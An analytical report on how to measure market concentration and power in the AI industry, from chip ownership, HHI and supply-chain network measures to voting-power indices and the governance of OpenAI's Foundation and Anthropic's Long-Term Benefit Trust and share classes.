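Nobody publishes a register of chip owners, so Epoch AI estimated ownership from sales. According to its *Methodology*, Nvidia has disclosed that its largest four or five customers provide roughly half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divided that half among the companies using analysts' estimates, then checked the result against what each company spends on equipment. The five companies' share of all computing power is well above half because Google and Amazon also design their own chips. Google's own chips come to almost 4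 million H100-equivalents, about a fifth of the world total.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings, including the chips it buys from Nvidia, at roughly 25 per cent of the total. The other four companies would then share 46 per cent. If those four were equal in size, the five would contribute 25² + 4 × 11.5² = 1,154 to the HHI. Even the most uneven split that keeps Google the largest owner would contribute less than 1,700. So a market in which five companies own 71 per cent of the total may not count as highly concentrated by the American standard. That might reassure someone looking to rent computing power, since five large owners are better than one, but it is less reassuring to someone who worries about how few companies decide where most of the world's AI hardware goes.

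Owning chips is also different from using them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the dataset behind these estimates, counts computing power that a developer rents as the cloud company's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s and Anthropic 1.19 million, and that both owned very little of it. A table of chip ownership would therefore almost leave out two of the most important AI companies, while a table of usage would not show that other companies own most of the chips they use.

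Measured by use, the leading AI developers account for less than half of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI labs inside Google, Meta and SpaceX used about 6 million H100-equivalents, out of around 16 million that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates were running. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers and to systems that choose advertisements and social media posts. This could change quickly. In a deliberately simple projection, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the total and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's triples. The two companies would then be using about 80 per cent of the total within five years.

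### Drawing the market's boundary

Estimates of Nvidia's market share depend heavily on how the market is defined. The OECD cites a 90 per cent share in 2023 for GPUs, the type of processor Nvidia makes. Akimitsu gives 86 per cent for AI accelerators in general. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of all AI computing power. The years differ, and Emberson counts accumulated computing power while the others count sales, but much of the drop comes from including the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves. Because the HHI squares each share, a 90 per cent share adds 8,100 to it and a 60 per cent share adds 3,600.

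The higher figures are more relevant to a company that wants to buy chips for its own data centre, because Google has mostly kept its chips in its own data centres. A company willing to rent can get those chips through Google's cloud, so the lower figure is more relevant to it. A broader market definition can also hide competitors' reliance on the same supplier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that almost all AI computing power comes from one chip manufacturer in Taiwan, so a customer who leaves Nvidia for Google probably still relies on the same factories.

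Concentration in advanced packaging also depends on how the market is defined. Akimitsu's figure of 8,100 is for CoWoS, TSMC's own process, but Intel and Samsung have competing processes. More sales data would not show how easily chip designers could switch to them. The figure is too high if designers could switch without much delay, and about right if switching means redesigning the chip.

### Usage, releases and revenue

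Akimitsu's estimate for models uses data from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models through one connection. On 20 July 2026 the largest provider there had 19 per cent of usage, and no other provider reached 16 per cent. Akimitsu acknowledges that this is a snapshot of one platform. OpenRouter is also meant for people who want to switch between models easily, so its data probably make usage look more evenly spread than it is. Epoch AI estimates that around one billion people use OpenAI's products, and those who use ChatGPT on a phone don't go through OpenRouter.

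China's share of AI is anywhere between 5 and 66 per cent, depending on what one measures:

- Chinese developers' models had about 66 per cent of usage on OpenRouter in July 2026.
- Chinese organisations released 48 per cent of the frontier models in Akimitsu's 2025 sample.
- China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.
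- Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, leaving out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled chips would make them about a third of China's total.

These figures are consistent with one another. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so any cloud company can run them and compete on price, and a cheap model can handle an enormous number of requests while earning little. Usage is the better guide to whose models shape the software people write. Revenue matters more for who will be able to pay for the next generation of chips, and ownership matters more for who could keep operating if trade stopped.

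### Concentration and market power

Market power usually means the ability to keep prices above cost, or quality below what competition would require, without losing too many customers. A high HHI doesn't prove that a firm has it. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro, who argued in 2019 that higher concentration can mean that efficient firms have won customers from worse ones, and that what matters is why it rose. Berry and two co-authors warned the same year against inferring market power directly from concentration, and called for studies of particular industries instead.

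Measured concentration depends on market boundaries in ordinary markets too. In research that Akimitsu summarises, Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues found that concentration in the United States rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 while falling in local markets. One possible explanation is that national chains opened shops in towns that previously had only one, which raised the chains' national share and gave people in those towns more choice.

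Akimitsu answers that the layers of the AI chain are narrow steps with few or no substitutes, so a high score reflects a real bottleneck. That is convincing for lithography, where anyone who wants to print the finest circuits has to deal with ASML. It is less convincing as a general rule, because it assumes that substitutes are scarce, which an investigation would need to establish. The argument also relies on dependence, so market shares are only part of the case for a bottleneck.

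A low score can also mislead. Ten cloud companies with a tenth of the market each would score only 1,000, but if switching were slow, each would still have power over its existing customers. The OECD lists high switching costs and customer inertia as features of cloud markets, and in November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should face extra obligations. Market shares also leave out links between firms, such as when a company invests in a rival and rents computing power to it. Network measures are designed to capture these links.

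In its 2026 assessment, the OECD counted 9 developers of general language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. It also found that the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price had risen from two to eight over three years. Chips and cloud services, it says, have high fixed costs, economies of scale and long development times, which tend to keep the number of suppliers small. The five largest US technology companies spent $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and forecasters expect them to spend $660 billion in 2026, which few newcomers can match. The OECD does not conclude that concentration in chips and cloud services has harmed competition. It says the effect depends on how the companies behave.

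The OECD's evidence on models covers what developers offer, because reliable data on their market shares is hard to get. Eight developers can each have the best model at some price while most customers stay with one or two of them. The OECD also expects switching to become more expensive as companies connect AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, to more of their internal systems. A business that needs six months to retest those connections has less reason to switch to a rival's cheaper model, especially if the rival will lose its lead before testing ends.

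## Measuring dependence and control

Suppose five AI developers each have a fifth of the market for models. The HHI is 5 × 20² = 2,000. Three of them rent all their computing power from cloud provider A, and the other two rent from provider B. If we count the same sales by cloud provider, A has 60 per cent and B has 40 per cent, and the HHI rises to 60² + 40² = 5,200. If both providers buy their chips from one designer, counting by designer gives 10,000. One developer shutting down would remove a fifth of the market's supply, while provider A could remove three-fifths by cutting off its customers.

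Counting by supplier is an improvement, but it still measures market shares. If each developer splits its work equally between the two clouds, the index falls only from 5,200 to 5,000, even though every developer now has a working account with a second provider and could shift its work there. The index also doesn't change if a third cloud opens and wins no customers, although that cloud weakens A's position, as the second lender does in Emerson's example.

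### Mapping who supplies whom

Cen and colleagues built their map of the supply chain from news articles, press releases and company blogs. For each of their 36 starting developers, they searched Google month by month from November 2022 for words such as "partnership" and "acquisition". They then used a language model to extract every pair of related organisations from each page, along with the type and direction of the relationship. They found about 9,700 organisations in more than 13,000 documents. After they dropped names that appeared fewer than three times, 4,520 organisations remained, with 37,472 links between them. Links run from supplier to customer and from investor to recipient, while partnerships run both ways.

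They also checked a random sample of 50 relationships by hand. Of these, 45 were right in every field, one had the wrong status, and they could not check the other four. That is good evidence that the relationships are mostly real, but it doesn't show how many are missing.

Several measures can rank actors in a network like this. Degree is the number of links an actor has. Betweenness measures how often an actor lies on the shortest path between two others, so brokers between separate groups score highly. PageRank gives an actor a high score when other high-scoring actors link to it. Cen and colleagues also count the actors within two steps downstream.

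| Actor | Degree | Betweenness | PageRank | Actors within two steps downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,345 | 0.163 | 0.044 | 1,773 |
| NVIDIA | 1,163 | 0.120 | 0.044 | 1,817 |
| Microsoft | 1,031 | 0.115 | 0.034 | 1,737 |
| OpenAI | 981 | 0.086 | 0.051 | 1,569 |
| Anthropic | 771 | 0.071 | 0.041 | 1,598 |
| Amazon | 522 | 0.040 | 0.014 | 1,660 |

Amazon has about half as many links as OpenAI but reaches more actors downstream, so the number of links is a poor guide to how far a supplier's decisions could spread.

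OpenAI ranks first on PageRank, but in this network PageRank may measure dependence more than power. A link raises the PageRank of the actor that receives it, which here is the customer or the company taking the investment. When only supply links are counted, OpenAI scores 0.033 and NVIDIA, which sells chips to much of the industry, scores 0.011. Abeltino and colleagues object more generally that having many incoming links doesn't give an actor the votes or the decisive position it needs to control an outcome.

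SpringRank takes the direction of supply links into account. It treats each link as a spring that pulls the supplier one step above the customer, then finds the heights that leave the springs least stretched. In a simple chain of suppliers, the scores follow the order of the chain. Two firms that supply each other equally get the same score. TSMC has the highest score, followed by the chip company Groq and several firms that build or rent out data centres, such as Crusoe and IREN. The US government and its agencies are near the bottom because they buy AI. Their power to license or forbid sales doesn't affect the ranking, since regulation isn't a supply link. A high score also doesn't imply power over customers. Crusoe's customers, for example, might easily rent from a rival instead.

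Neither ASML, despite its monopoly, nor TSMC is among the 15 best-connected actors, and ASML is also not among the six with the highest SpringRank. A chokepoint can have few links, because a company with a handful of customers can still be indispensable to everyone who buys from those customers.

Cen and colleagues look for chokepoints by sorting actors into clusters that deal with one another often, then counting each actor's neighbours outside its own cluster. Google has 574, OpenAI 496 and Microsoft 459. Among computing and hardware links, NVIDIA leads with 165, and TSMC is eighth with 27, behind Intel and OpenAI. This method identifies well-connected brokers, but a broker is a chokepoint only if others cannot go around it. Links between clusters are also common, making up about 55 per cent of all links in the network.

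Flow betweenness, one of the measures that Abeltino and colleagues review, suits this purpose better. It measures how much of the greatest possible flow between two actors passes through a third. It includes longer routes and limits each route to the capacity of its smallest link. A factory that every advanced chip has to pass through would score highly even if it had few customers. But the calculation needs the capacity of each link, which press releases seldom give.

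### How concentrated the network is

The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when every actor has the same number of links to nearly 1 when one actor has them all. Cen and colleagues calculate a Gini of 0.835 for established links between companies, and the best-connected tenth of companies have 80 per cent of the links. Computing and hardware are the most concentrated part of the network, with a Gini of 0.881 and 85.5 per cent of links in the top tenth. Data is the least concentrated, at 0.764 and 71 per cent.

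The HHI for computing and hardware is 540 on the usual scale, equivalent to about 18 equal companies, which would look unconcentrated in a merger case. Yet Nvidia alone sells about 86 per cent of AI accelerators. The figures differ so much because Cen and colleagues count links without weighting them by size, so OpenAI's commitment to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft counts the same as a small pilot project. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting by revenue would show more concentration, which seems right for chips.

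Repeated press coverage, however, does add weight, because Cen and colleagues merge reports of the same type of relationship between the same pair only within a month. A deal that the press mentions every month for a year therefore counts twelve times. Microsoft and OpenAI have an investment link in all 48 months of the data, though Microsoft did not make a new investment every month. The full network also includes relationships that have since ended, such as Microsoft's exclusive access to OpenAI's technology.

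The choice of starting companies also probably exaggerates NVIDIA's lead among hardware companies. The list of 36 includes NVIDIA but not AMD, TSMC or ASML, so the monthly searches looked for NVIDIA's deals by name and found TSMC's only when they came up in news about another company. The searches were in English, and Yahoo Finance, TechCrunch and VentureBeat, the three sites that got extra searches, supply about 45 per cent of the extracted relationships. The Gini of 0.835 is therefore best read as a description of public announcements about AI, and the comparison between hardware and data is more informative than either number alone.

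### Is the network becoming more concentrated?

Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising even as more organisations join the network. The Gini coefficient and the top tenth's share fell during 2023 but have trended upwards over the whole period from December 2022 to June 2026. They also cite a rise in 1/HHI, the equal-sized equivalent, as support. But by their own definition, a higher 1/HHI means that links are spread more evenly, so this rise is evidence against their conclusion.

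All three trends can happen at once. In this invented example, a small network grows mostly by adding tiny actors:

| | Early network | Later network |
|---|---|---|
| Large actors | 4, with 15% of links each | 10, with 8% each |
| Small actors | 16, with 2.5% each | 90, with about 0.2% each |
| Gini coefficient | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Share of the top tenth | 30% | 80% |
| HHI | 1,000 | 644 |
| Equal-sized equivalent (1/HHI) | 10 | 15.5 |

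Inequality rises sharply because most newcomers have hardly any links. The "top tenth" also grows from two actors to ten, so its share rises even though each of the large actors loses nearly half of its own.

Something similar has probably happened in the real network, where the number of actors has grown steadily. The largest companies may well be adding links faster than the fringe, as Cen and colleagues suggest, but the group at the top has been widening. For the fear that two or three firms are taking over, 1/HHI is a more relevant measure than the Gini. Its rise is mildly reassuring about announced partnerships but not about chips, because a company can announce partnerships with ten developers who all need the same factory.

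Cen and colleagues also compare 1/HHI for links involving models (27.6) with the number of developers they started from (36). They argue that a value below 36 shows both that the model supply chain is concentrated and that their coverage is good. This is a weak test, because that part of the network has 1,204 companies and complete coverage does not require 1/HHI to be below 36.

### Ownership chains and votes

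An actor can also gain control by owning shares, sometimes through several intermediaries. Cen and colleagues' data include a chain in which Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Abu Dhabi company G42, G42 helped found the investment firm MGX, and MGX invested in OpenAI. That chain probably gives Microsoft no control over OpenAI. A good measure has to distinguish chains like this from those that do give control.

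The simplest method, which Abeltino and colleagues trace to La Porta and co-authors in 1999, follows the votes upwards from a company until it reaches an owner whom nobody else controls. An owner counts as controlling a company when it has more than a fixed share of the votes, such as 20 per cent. Through a chain of companies, an owner can control a company in which it has only a small economic stake. If A owns 51 per cent of B, B owns 51 per cent of C, and C owns 51 per cent of D, then A can decide what D does, even though its economic stake in D is only 0.51³, or about 13 per cent.

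Another method adds up the value of everything an actor controls, directly or through others:

Control of i = sum over j of C(i, j) × (value of j + control of j)

C(i, j) is i's degree of control over j. Suppose firm X fully controls firm Y, which is worth 10, and Y fully controls firm Z, which is worth 40. Y then controls a total value of 40, and X controls 10 + 40 = 50. In 2011, Vitali and co-authors used this approach and found that 737 shareholders, about 0.6 per cent of the total, controlled nearly 80 per cent of the revenue of transnational corporations.

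The formula fails when ownership is circular. If B and C control each other, B's control is 40 plus C's, and C's control is 10 plus B's. Combining the two makes B's control equal to itself plus 50, which is impossible. A corrected version subtracts the control that only circulates within the loop.

Tracing majority ownership doesn't work well for AI, where many of the important investments are minority stakes. ASML bought about 11 per cent of the developer Mistral in 2025 and got a seat on a committee that advises on its strategy. Under a 20 per cent threshold, ASML counts as having no influence. Shareholding data also wouldn't show the consultation and exclusivity rights that FTC staff found in cloud companies' investments, since those rights are in contracts.

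Voting-power measures handle minority stakes better. A voter's Banzhaf index is the fraction of all possible groups of the other voters that would lose without that voter but win with them. With n voters, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible groups of the others.

Take a company with three shareholders who decide by simple majority:

- With 50.1, 25.9 and 24 per cent of the votes, the largest holder makes the difference in all four possible groups. Its index is 1 and the others' is 0, so 50.1 per cent of the votes gives all the power.
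- With 49, 26 and 25 per cent, any two holders can outvote the third. Each makes the difference in two groups out of four, so all three have an index of 0.5. The holder with 49 per cent has exactly as much power as the one with 25.

A shareholder's power depends heavily on how the remaining shares are distributed. If 51 people had 1 per cent each, a holder with 49 per cent would need only two of them to win a vote, while they could win without it only if all 51 voted together. The large holder's index would be almost 1.

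Power indices can give different results for the same distribution of votes. The Shapley–Shubik index measures how often each voter would cast the deciding vote if voters joined one at a time in random order. When three holders have 50, 25 and 25 per cent of the votes, it gives the largest holder two-thirds of the power, while the Banzhaf index, rescaled so that everyone's power adds up to 1, gives that holder 60 per cent.

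Both measures are calculated from the voting rule and don't predict how people will vote. The Banzhaf index treats every group of voters as equally likely to form, but founders who have worked together for years will usually vote together. The answer also depends on the decision. At Anthropic, the co-founders' share would settle most stockholder votes, but a trust elects most of the directors. A cloud provider with no shares has an index of zero, even if the company couldn't train a model without it.

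Abeltino and colleagues describe newer methods that simulate votes across a whole ownership network and trace how decisive votes carry control from one company to another. One of them, network power flow, also counts intermediaries such as large asset managers, which pass on control without being at the end of the chain, but it leaves out suppliers.

### Composite indices

An index could try to include resources, votes and contracts together. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, propose one that compares actors in pairs, building on the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 analysis of power. Its main components are:

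- **Bases**, the resources that A could use to influence B. For a cloud provider, these include its data centres.
- **Means**, the way A uses them, such as threatening not to renew a contract.
- **Scope**, the parts of B's behaviour that A can affect, such as which models a developer trains.
- **Degree**, how much A changes the probability that B does each of these things.

Kim and colleagues add the cost to A of exerting influence and the cost to B of complying or refusing. Of these measures, the cost of refusing is closest to dependence in Emerson's sense, because it depends on B's alternatives.

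Combining the components is difficult, partly because the ranking can depend on their weights. Suppose a cloud provider scores 0.9 for degree and 0.2 for scope, because it could stop a developer's training entirely but has little control over anything else. A regulator scores 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, the regulator ranks higher, by 0.60 to 0.55. With weights of 0.7 for degree and 0.3 for scope, the provider ranks higher, by 0.69 to 0.56. The theory does not determine which weights are correct, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the components may not be comparable. Adding the components can also give an actor credit for a resource it cannot use. Kim and colleagues leave open the option of reporting the components separately, which avoids both problems but gives up the single ranking that would make the index easy to use.

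The index also starts from four broad groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. NVIDIA and OpenAI would be in the same group, so the index would not show OpenAI's need for NVIDIA's chips. Kim and colleagues recognise that the groups are not uniform and suggest that the final index could split the technology sector into about ten actors.

The paper that proposes the index does not compute it, and no computed version appears to exist. The paper recommends choosing the indicators by the Delphi method, in which experts answer surveys anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own until the answers settle. Anonymity is meant to keep experts from large companies from intimidating the others, which is a sensible precaution. But the panel would include people from the companies being measured, who would have an interest in which indicators it picked.

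The AI Pluralism Index is further developed and has pilot scores for AI providers. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) scores companies on participation by affected people, inclusivity, transparency and accountability, weighted equally. Companies earn credit only for practices with public evidence, such as a consultation that records what happened to each proposal.

The way missing evidence is treated can change a score substantially. Suppose a category has ten indicators, but public evidence exists for only four, which average 0.75. Treating the other six as zero gives a score of 0.30, ignoring them gives 0.75, and assuming full marks gives 0.90. Mushkani recommends reporting the whole range, and using the lowest figure when buying AI or when safety is at stake.

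This index mostly measures formal arrangements, though a few rules that reduce dependence, such as guarantees that customers can export their data, also raise a company's score. A company with no competitors could still score well if it ran excellent consultations, and a company could score badly for publishing little even if its customers could easily leave.

### Influence over benchmarks

The people who write popular benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models, help decide what counts as progress. This gives them influence even without controlling supplies or votes. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, studied a registry of 248 benchmarks and a catalogue of 418 models. They scored each benchmark by its academic citations and its popularity on GitHub, a site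 for sharing code, then divided the score equally among its authors' institutions.

Cebrian and colleagues conclude that influence over testing is more concentrated than the making of models. One institution had 31 per cent of the influence, while the most prolific developer made 17 per cent of models. The top three institutions had nearly half of the influence, and the Gini coefficient was 0.89. The United States, China and the United Kingdom produced 83 per cent of the benchmarks.

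Their own figures cast doubt on this. A 31 per cent share would by itself add 0.31² = 0.096 to the HHI, measured from 0 to 1, but they report a total of 0.042. If that total is right, no institution can have more than 20.5 per cent, the square root of 0.042. That is not much above 17 per cent, so the contrast between models and benchmarks nearly disappears. A separate robustness check starts from a Gini of 0.675, not 0.89. The data also have weak points, including a language model's guesses about each author's institution. A few institutions plausibly have a large influence, but the size of their lead is uncertain.

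Cebrian and colleagues found no statistically significant change in concentration over time. They also simulated a community that prefers popular benchmarks but tires of overused ones. One benchmark came to dominate when almost no new ones appeared, however strongly people disliked overuse, but concentration collapsed when new ones appeared at even a very low rate. The threshold for this collapse deserves little weight because it works out at roughly one new benchmark in a run of 10,000 steps, which seems too few for so large an effect. The general result still fits Emerson's theory, in which alternatives matter more than complaints. Writing a new benchmark also takes fairly few resources, so influence of this kind should be easier to challenge, provided that developers and journalists pay attention to the new benchmark.

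### Comparing the measures

| Measure | What it captures | Data | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHI by seller | How unevenly sales are spread | Market shares | Sellers that share a supplier |
| HHI by supplier | How much of a market relies on the same source | Who buys from whom | Whether customers could switch |
| Degree | Who has the most reported dealings | A list of links | The size of deals; chokepoints with few customers |
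| Betweenness | Who connects otherwise separate actors | A list of links | Longer routes around the broker |
| PageRank | Who receives links from well-connected actors | Links with a direction | Can reward dependence when links run from supplier to customer |
| SpringRank | Who is upstream of whom | Supply links with a direction | Whether the upstream firm has rivals |
| Gini coefficient and top-tenth share | Inequality among actors | Shares of links, sales or influence | Can rise because many tiny actors have joined |
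| Ownership tracing | Who is at the top of a chain of shareholders | Shareholdings and voting rights | Minority influence and contract terms |
| Banzhaf index | How often a voter decides the outcome | Votes and the decision rule | Who usually votes together; suppliers without votes |
| AI Power Disparity Index | How one actor can influence another, and at what cost | Expert judgements, still to be collected | No scores yet, and no agreed weights |
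| AI Pluralism Index | Published governance practices | Public documents | Whether users have an alternative |
| Benchmark influence | Whose tests attract attention | Citations, GitHub activity, authors' institutions | Whether developers could ignore the tests |

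## AI companies controlled by a nonprofit or a trust

The people who control an AI company may own little or none of it. A nonprofit chooses OpenAI's directors, and a trust with no financial stake chooses most of Anthropic's. The founders of both companies worried that investors would push for profit at the expense of safety, so they gave someone else the legal right to overrule them. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) identifies only one other company where self-appointed guardians of a social mission could overrule investors whose interests clashed sharply with it, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's under its former owner Unilever. OpenAI is the best place to see how much power these rights give in practice, because its guardians have already been through an open conflict.

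### OpenAI's capped profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they wanted, so they created a for-profit subsidiary in which investors and employees could hold stakes. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in it, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests conflicted with the nonprofit's mission.

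The subsidiary's contracts also capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, so someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. While the stake was worth far less than that, its owner had as much reason to want more profit as an investor in an ordinary company. The cap therefore did little to reduce the pressure for profit before an enormous success, and limiting that pressure was left to the board.

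### How the board dismissed Sam Altman and lost

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever ran the company. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Any four members could dismiss the chief executive, and no investor had a vote.

1. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, heard the news only shortly before the public did.
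2. Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the board to reverse the decision. The talks failed, and on Sunday night the board hired an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive.
3. Within hours, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there.
4. On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The letter said that Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Sutskever signed it too.
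5. Late on Tuesday, the board agreed to bring Altman back. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him. Altman regained his own seat the following March.

The board kept its formal authority throughout. No court struck down the dismissal, and shareholders could not vote against it. But the company was about to lose almost all its staff. OpenAI's employees had always been free to resign individually, and Microsoft's offer let them move together to a company with the computing power and a licence to OpenAI's technology. The board had no comparable alternative. Reporters wrote at the time that it had asked Anthropic about a merger and that Anthropic had declined.

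So this was mostly a case of dependence. Ignorance mattered earlier, since the directors said they couldn't rely on what Altman told them, but they lost after they had made their decision. They also weakened their position by telling staff and partners almost nothing about their reasons. A board that could publish a specific, damaging charge might have kept some staff on its side, so the episode doesn't prove that a board must always lose to its employees.

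Money was clearly one of the staff's motives. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have made those shares nearly worthless. Many also liked Altman or thought the board had blundered, and the letter doesn't show how much each reason mattered.

### The 2025 restructuring

Altman's return left the nonprofit legally in control. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would give up control, but it abandoned the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general had a say because OpenAI's parent was a charity, incorporated in Delaware and working in California, and the law dedicates a charity's assets to its purpose. Fried and Reiter point out that OpenAI's origin as a charity made it hard for the company to limit its guardians'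 power.

The two attorneys general accepted a different plan in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no profit cap. The Foundation received about 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest. OpenAI defended the change by saying that the nonprofit remained in control and now had a stake worth about $130 billion to spend on its mission.

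The Foundation's control comes from a separate special share called Class N. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy and Aguilar, 2026) explains that this share gives the Foundation almost complete control over who sits on the company's board, and sole authority over "safety and security decisions". The Foundation could sell its entire 26 per cent stake and keep both powers. Bracy and Aguilar, who belong to a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, object that the company's articles never define a safety and security decision. A three-month delay for further testing, for example, could count as a safety decision or as an ordinary commercial one, and that classification determines who makes it.

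The attorneys general attached conditions:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
- The Foundation's safety and security committee can stop the release of a model, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of certain major changes.
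- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the chair of that committee, must not sit on the company's board.

The last condition addresses an obvious weakness, the overlap between the two boards. At the time of the restructuring, the Foundation had eight directors, and all but one were also directors of the company. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. A Foundation board of eight could meet the condition with six shared members, so most of its members would still be among the company directors it has the power to dismiss. However, directors who sit on both boards know what the company is doing, and a fully separate Foundation board would be more independent but probably worse informed. Kolter attends the company's board meetings without a vote, which looks like a sensible compromise and could be extended to more people.

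According to Bracy, California's approval depended on binding commitments that the Foundation would keep operating as a genuine nonprofit. The state's attorney general has confirmed a continuing investigation into OpenAI. The conditions can also change, and a critic of the structure told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement if it made it harder to sell shares to the public at a good price.

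Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was an early donor, challenged its move away from charity in court. The verdict in May 2026 left the new structure in place. Two months later, Bracy still described the Foundation as controlling the board of a company preparing to go public. The trial concerned OpenAI's past conduct towards a donor, so it did not test whether the Foundation's directors would use their powers when doing so was expensive.

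### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic was founded as a company, not a charity, so it has no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect. Its founders made it a public benefit corporation, then decided that this wasn't enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the directors of such a corporation are allowed to protect the public, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them, and stockholders have no reason to insist that they protect the public.

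The trust is meant to be a stockholder with that reason. It holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some directors. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the outside lawyers who designed the trust for Anthropic, describe how the number of directors it elects was to grow from one of five to two and then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The trust also receives advance notice of certain major decisions.

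Anthropic chose the first five trustees, and the trustees have since elected their own successors for one-year terms. They must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments. They can ask Anthropic for any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, but the company may refuse some requests, for instance to protect customers' confidential data or when the effort would be clearly disproportionate.

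Anthropic's trust can't dismiss the chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that it can only elect and remove its own directors, who would then have to act. At OpenAI in 2023, the board responsible for the mission could dismiss Altman itself. Anthropic's trustees would need to persuade their directors or replace them, which is slower and gives everyone else more time to respond. The delay might also prevent a rushed decision like the one at OpenAI.

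Even a trust entitled to elect most of a company's board may not have a majority in practice. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an October 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) worked out who had elected each director. Of the seven seats, common stockholders had filled two, with Dario and Daniela Amodei, the chief executive and the president, and investors with preferred stock had filled one. The other four belonged to the trust, but one of them had been empty since May. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive breaks ties. For several months, then, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the others on a matter that divided them. The trustees could have filled the empty seat, so the cause wasn't a weak charter.

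### The power to remove the trust

Trustees and stockholders can agree to change Anthropic's trust. Until the trust gained its board majority, trustees and directors could also do so. Under what Anthropic calls a "failsafe", a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the trust's power grows.

Critics objected that the trust might then be unable to do anything investors disliked. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders couldn't tell how large the supermajority was or who might form it. The details make all the difference. If 85 per cent of votes were needed and the founders held 20 per cent, investors could do nothing without the founders. If 60 per cent were enough, the investors could act alone. (Both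 thresholds are invented.)

loops looked for the failsafe in the company's charter and found only a way to convert the trust's stock that required the trust's own consent, so the override had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. Anthropic has since released it. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, the company attached the trust and founder agreements to its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. Investors, in other words, got to read the rules about three years after Anthropic began citing the trust as evidence of its commitment to safety.

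### What the share sale changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The company now has five classes of stock, which separate financial rights from voting rights.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, and at most 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
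| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general stockholder matters | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Class F share is new. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders had never had extra votes before, and that the share was meant to protect them from outside shareholders. The share carries the deciding vote on stockholder proposals and in electing the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Issuing more stock can't dilute its voting power.

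Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so four of the seven are usually enough, although some decisions need more. If no majority agrees, the share's votes follow the way Class A holders voted. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder also has about 1.6 per cent of the total vote through ordinary shares. Adding these 11.2 per cent to the share's votes would give the founders about 61 per cent if they all voted the same way.

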